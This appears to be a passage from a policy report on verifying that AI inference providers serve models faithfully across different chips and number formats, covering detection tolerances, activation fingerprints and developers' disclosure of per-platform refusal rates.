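Honest providers' results vary more when they use different chips, which makes cheating harder to detect. In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, honest providers could use either A100 or H200 GPUs, and the checker could not reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting or a bug that affected 1% of tokens. When both sides used the same H200 set-up, it caught even the smallest changes within a few thousand tokens.

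Providers can also send a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations. Detecting an FP8 KV cache with near-perfect accuracy took 0.28 bytes per token when both the provider and the checker used H200s, and 7.25 bytes, 26 times as much, when the provider used A100s. At the 1% false alarm rate allowed in these tests, a regulator who checked 10,000 honest batches a day would wrongly flag about 100 and have to retest each with more tokens.

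A check that tolerates large numerical differences can fail to catch tampering. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) describes a small accelerator whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to represent texts, differed a lot from FP32 versions. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest result would also let an attacker displace the correct document in practically every search. By contrast, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) set its tolerance at twice the largest honest error on the GPU in use. It caught every injected corruption and rejected no honest results.

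A checker can also imitate the provider's rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the arithmetic of Nvidia's tensor cores on a CPU, but Cooper and colleagues say it is about ten times slower. They call exact agreement between chips from different makers an open problem, so error rates may be higher than these Nvidia figures when the provider uses TPUs and the checker uses GPUs. All these methods need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them to check Claude or Gemini.

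### What developers disclose

Reflection's refusal rates for each number format are a good example of disclosure, though they cover only a change of precision, not a move to another maker's chip. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot compared its reference version of the open Kimi K2 model with the versions other companies serve. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some of those versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference in how they called tools. This comparison measures quality, but Moonshot could publish refusal rates in the same way.

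Closed developers disclose less useful information on this question. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro named TPUs as the training hardware, but that doesn't identify the chip, number format or kernels used to produce the safety results. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that it holds versions of Claude on different chips to strict equivalence standards, but it didn't publish scores for each platform.

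Repeating automated tests on each chip would cost little. If 10% of answers change at random, 1,000 prompts are enough to detect a 2-percentage-point shift in the refusal rate, and 16,000 are enough to detect half a point. For four chip families and two formats, 16,000 answers of 500 tokens each come to 64 million tokens, or a few hundred dollars at typical prices. Tests in which experts spend days trying to misuse a model are much harder to repeat. A developer could run those on one platform, report which one, and use the automated tests to check that the model behaves the same way on the others.
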